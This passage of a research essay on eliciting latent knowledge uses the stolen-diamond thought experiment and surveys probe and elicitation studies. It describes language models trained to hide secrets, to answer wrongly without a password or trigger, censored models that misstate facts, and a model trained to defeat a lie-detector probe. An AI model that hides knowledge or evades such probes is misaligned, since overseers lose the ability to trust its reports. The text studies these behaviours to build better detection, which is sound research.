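The opposite extreme, in which no future observation could separate the two cases, is also unusual. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues) points out that almost any part of the world could end up affecting what a camera sees, so a good predictor needs some model of what is out of view. It describes a language model as predicting the output of a wide "camera", which is the whole process that collects text from the internet. That text might include a newspaper report of a stolen diamond. For such a model, the training pressure to track hidden facts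 is more likely to be weak than absent.

The scale doesn't force the predictor to represent the diamond itself, though. If a thief leaves a glass replica of the same weight, the camera and the scale give the same results. To predict them, the predictor needs to represent only whether an object with the diamond's appearance and weight is on the pedestal. Each new test that rules out some fakes can bring the predictor's concept closer to the owner's, but the predictor still doesn't need to distinguish the diamond from a fake that passes every test.

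### Two harder versions

Even without a scale, the predictor might distinguish the quiet night from the power cut. If it is a transformer, it can still attend to the dark frames, and the post-trained networks discussed earlier kept much information that their reward didn't require. The reporter could then use this information. But the predictor might encode the power cut, which is evidence of a theft, without encoding the conclusion that a theft took place. The reporter would then have to draw that conclusion itself. An owner would be happy with a reporter that did so correctly, but the labels come from people who saw only the video, so training on them would not teach it how.

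In the other version, a test does separate the two cases, but no human can interpret it. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser measurements to an operator. The operator has the same data as the drone but sees only a cloud of points, so the drone may have much more usable information about the shape of nearby objects. A vault could likewise have a thousand vibration sensors whose readings shift slightly when the diamond leaves. A predictor trained on those readings would have to track the shift.

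I think this version of the problem justifies the most worry and the most hope. Training guarantees that a good predictor has the information, but people still can't label the cases that would teach a reporter to use it. They also couldn't easily check what the predictor has learned. Its internal variable might stand for "the diamond is there" or for "the pedestal vibrates at its usual pitch", and these agree unless someone swaps the diamond for a replica that keeps the pitch the same.

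### Five things that "the model knows" can mean

People who disagree about whether the predictor knows that the diamond is gone may be using the word differently. Here are five things that "the model knows X" can mean, each with a case that meets it but fails one of the others:

| Meaning | A case that meets it | What the same case fails |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read X from its activations | A predictor keeps a trace of the power cut that no later layer uses | Its decisions don't depend on X |
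| It needs X to predict well | A predictor trained on the scale has no way to answer questions | It can't report X |
| Its decisions depend on X | An agent in a vault with only a camera files an insurance claim when its internal estimate of theft is high | It doesn't need X to predict the video |
| Someone can recover X by querying its behaviour | An agent bets on the scale from a stored list of answers, and its bets together imply a chance of 0.44 | A probe can't read 0.44 from its activations during any one bet |
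| It can report X | A chatbot correctly explains that a screen would hide a theft, then approves a plan that uses one | Its decisions don't depend on X |

The vault's owner needs a reporter whose answers follow the predictor's own estimate, even on nights when the video would fool anyone. Correct answers on easy cases aren't enough, because the human simulator gives those too. The estimate must be present in the predictor's activations, and the reporter must read it. Whether the predictor needs the estimate to make its predictions matters mainly because, if it does, we have reason to expect the estimate to be there. The predictor's decisions don't have to depend on the estimate beforehand, because the reporter is meant to let the owner's decisions depend on it.

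People could also learn what the system knows from its choices if they could give it goals about the diamond itself. However, Hubinger and colleagues note that a user of a pure predictor can specify only observations, so the user can ask what would follow if the camera showed a diamond, but not if the diamond were actually there.

Researchers could test whether they have a direct translator or a human simulator if they could find the predictor's estimate of where the diamond is and change it, while keeping the actions and the predicted video the same. Only a direct translator's answer would change. Nobody would need to know where the diamond really is, but researchers would need to find the right representation to edit. An edit along a badly chosen direction can fail even when the network uses the information.

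### When does a representation count as a belief?

Philosophers have tried to say what more an internal state needs, beyond being decodable, to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer.
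- Coherence: they are consistent with each other, including when someone negates, combines or rephrases the sentences.
- Uniformity: the same decoding method works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the representation helps to determine what the model outputs.

The conditions grew out of the failures of earlier probes. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, in effect using accuracy as the only condition. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann tested these probes on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a dataset of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%.

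In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels by looking for a direction in the activations that treated a sentence and its negation as opposites, thus relying on coherence alone. Their method was also fragile. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that too many things besides truth are coherent in this way, including what most Westerners believe. Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023 and questioned whether such methods find a model's knowledge or just the most prominent feature of the text.

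Accuracy has the same weakness. Researchers can label a sentence as true only if its truth is settled, and among such sentences the true ones are also the ones that are easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. Similarly, the human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video, which is accurate on every training question and can be coherent and uniform too. Of the four conditions, only the use condition offers much chance of distinguishing that conclusion from the predictor's own view, by showing which of the two the predictor relies on to predict the video.

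Later experiments give the conditions some support. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four with linear probes. In large models, accuracy was strong, and pushing the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed behaviour. Training the probes on varied data produced a truth direction that was consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) gives a more specific example of use. Pushing a model's activations towards "incorrect" made it more likely to retract an answer, and pushing them towards "correct" made it less likely to.

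Friedman and Duede (2026) object in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that a state could meet the four conditions without being a belief. It might instead be what philosophers call acceptance, treating something as true for practical purposes. A night guard who responds to every alarm as a burglary accepts that there is a burglar, but may well believe a cat set it off. To tell belief from acceptance, we have to change the stakes while keeping the evidence the same, and see whether the state changes.

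The risk-averse agents discussed earlier show that the objection is about more than wording, because their internal weights mix belief with past losses. A probe could find such a weight, and editing it would change the agent's choices, but the weight would also vary with the size of the losses. Similarly, a vault system that treated theft as a very large loss might hold an estimate of the probability of theft that was higher than the evidence supports.

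Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models partly because they doubt that anyone can identify stable beliefs from a model's behaviour alone. Two later studies are more optimistic. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and use it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. They find that this works well for highly capable models.

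Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the probability a model reports is a sufficient statistic for its decisions in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* They gave four models evidence about patients and asked for the probability of a disease. In separate runs, they asked the models to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. If the reported probability contains everything about the disease that affects the decision, then learning the true diagnosis shouldn't help anyone who knows that probability predict the decision. If it does help, the decision reflects information that the report left out.

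Yamin and colleagues found some dependence of this kind in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. Adding the true diagnosis improved their predictions of the model's decision by less than 5% in nine combinations, and the largest improvement was 23%. Some of this could be noise rather than unreported knowledge, because a model's reports about the same patient typically varied by about 0.1 between runs. The study is still a good example of how decisions can depend on something a report omits, and it needs no access to the model's activations.

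### Getting hidden facts out of language models

A more direct way to study elicitation is to train a model to hide a fact and then try to extract it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues did this in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). One of their models learned from examples to give advice suited to a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. The researchers could often extract secrets by writing the start of the model's answer ("My secret is:") and letting the model continue. In two of their three settings, methods of this kind let a second model identify the secret over 90% of the time.

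Secrets that researchers add in one short round of training may be unusually easy to extract. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses models that already misstate facts. When asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often refuse to answer or say false things, but occasionally answer correctly.

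The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate questions on these subjects and chose 90 test questions from those that a Qwen3 model answered least accurately. They used an uncensored model to collect more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention, and checked the facts with another. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. The smaller of their two main models recovered 26% of the facts in its normal state and 73% after they fine-tuned it on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects.

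The fine-tuning data didn't cover the censored subjects, so it can't have taught the model those facts. A few, such as the use of candles to remember the protests, may have been easy to guess, but guessing is unlikely to explain such a large rise. It is less clear what the fine-tuning changed. Training on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful, so part of the effect may come from weakening the censorship rather than from teaching honesty.

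This experiment tests whether a model can report X, and the result depends on the conditions of the test. The model reports facts that it normally withholds after a small change to its weights, or when 16 unrelated questions and answers come before the prompt. Some methods that worked on artificial secrets didn't carry over to the Qwen3 models. For example, having the model write the user's side of the conversation worked very well for Cywiński and colleagues, but made the Qwen3 models' answers less honest. No method removed all the false statements.

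Casademunt and colleagues also asked the models to judge the accuracy of their own answers, which were presented as another model's. The censored models did this almost as well as an uncensored model. They could evidently judge an answer using facts they had not used when writing it.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, reads hidden answers from the activations instead. The method copies a police technique in which an examiner mentions the true detail of a crime among several false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto gives a model a multiple-choice question and records its activations at the end of each option. He computes a direction by averaging the difference between the activations for the right option and those for the wrong ones, using questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. On a new question, the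 option whose activations lie furthest along that direction counts as the one the model recognises.

| Model | Hidden or removed answers recovered | Same method on questions the model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to answer wrongly | 70–87% | 28–40% |
| Model trained to answer wrongly without a trigger phrase | 85% | 30% |
| Model that answers properly only with a password | 93% | about 30% |
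| Model after training to remove the knowledge | 39% | 35% |

Guessing would give 25%. The method recovered 85% of those answers before the training that produced the last row, so it distinguishes a model that is hiding an answer from one that can no longer produce it. It can't distinguish an answer the model has lost from one it never had. Even when the score is low, the weights may still hold some of the knowledge, since other researchers have restored some of it with a little further training.

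The main results concern whether a probe can read X. Dingeto also tested whether the model's decisions depend on X by adding the direction to the activations at a wrong option. The model then chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The direction clearly has some influence, but adding it usually didn't make the model choose the wrong option, and Dingeto doesn't claim that the model needs this direction to answer.

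The method also has an important weakness in detecting deliberate deception. When Dingeto trained a model specifically to defeat the probe, recovery fell to the level seen for questions whose answers the model didn't know, even though the model could still answer correctly when given its trigger.

In both experiments, people already knew the answers. This makes it possible to score the results, but it also means neither experiment distinguishes a direct translator from a human simulator. Dingeto's direction might represent "this option is true" or "an expert would mark this option as correct", which agree on every question in the test. The facts about Tiananmen Square also come from what people wrote.

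A closer test of the vault problem would give the predictor evidence that the labellers don't have. Researchers could train a predictor on both the camera and the scale, have people label the training answers using only the camera, and then check the reporter's answers against the scale readings. If the reporter kept reporting that the diamond was there when the predictor predicted a scale reading too low for that, it would be simulating the labellers. If it reported that the diamond was gone, it would have given them information they couldn't get from the camera.
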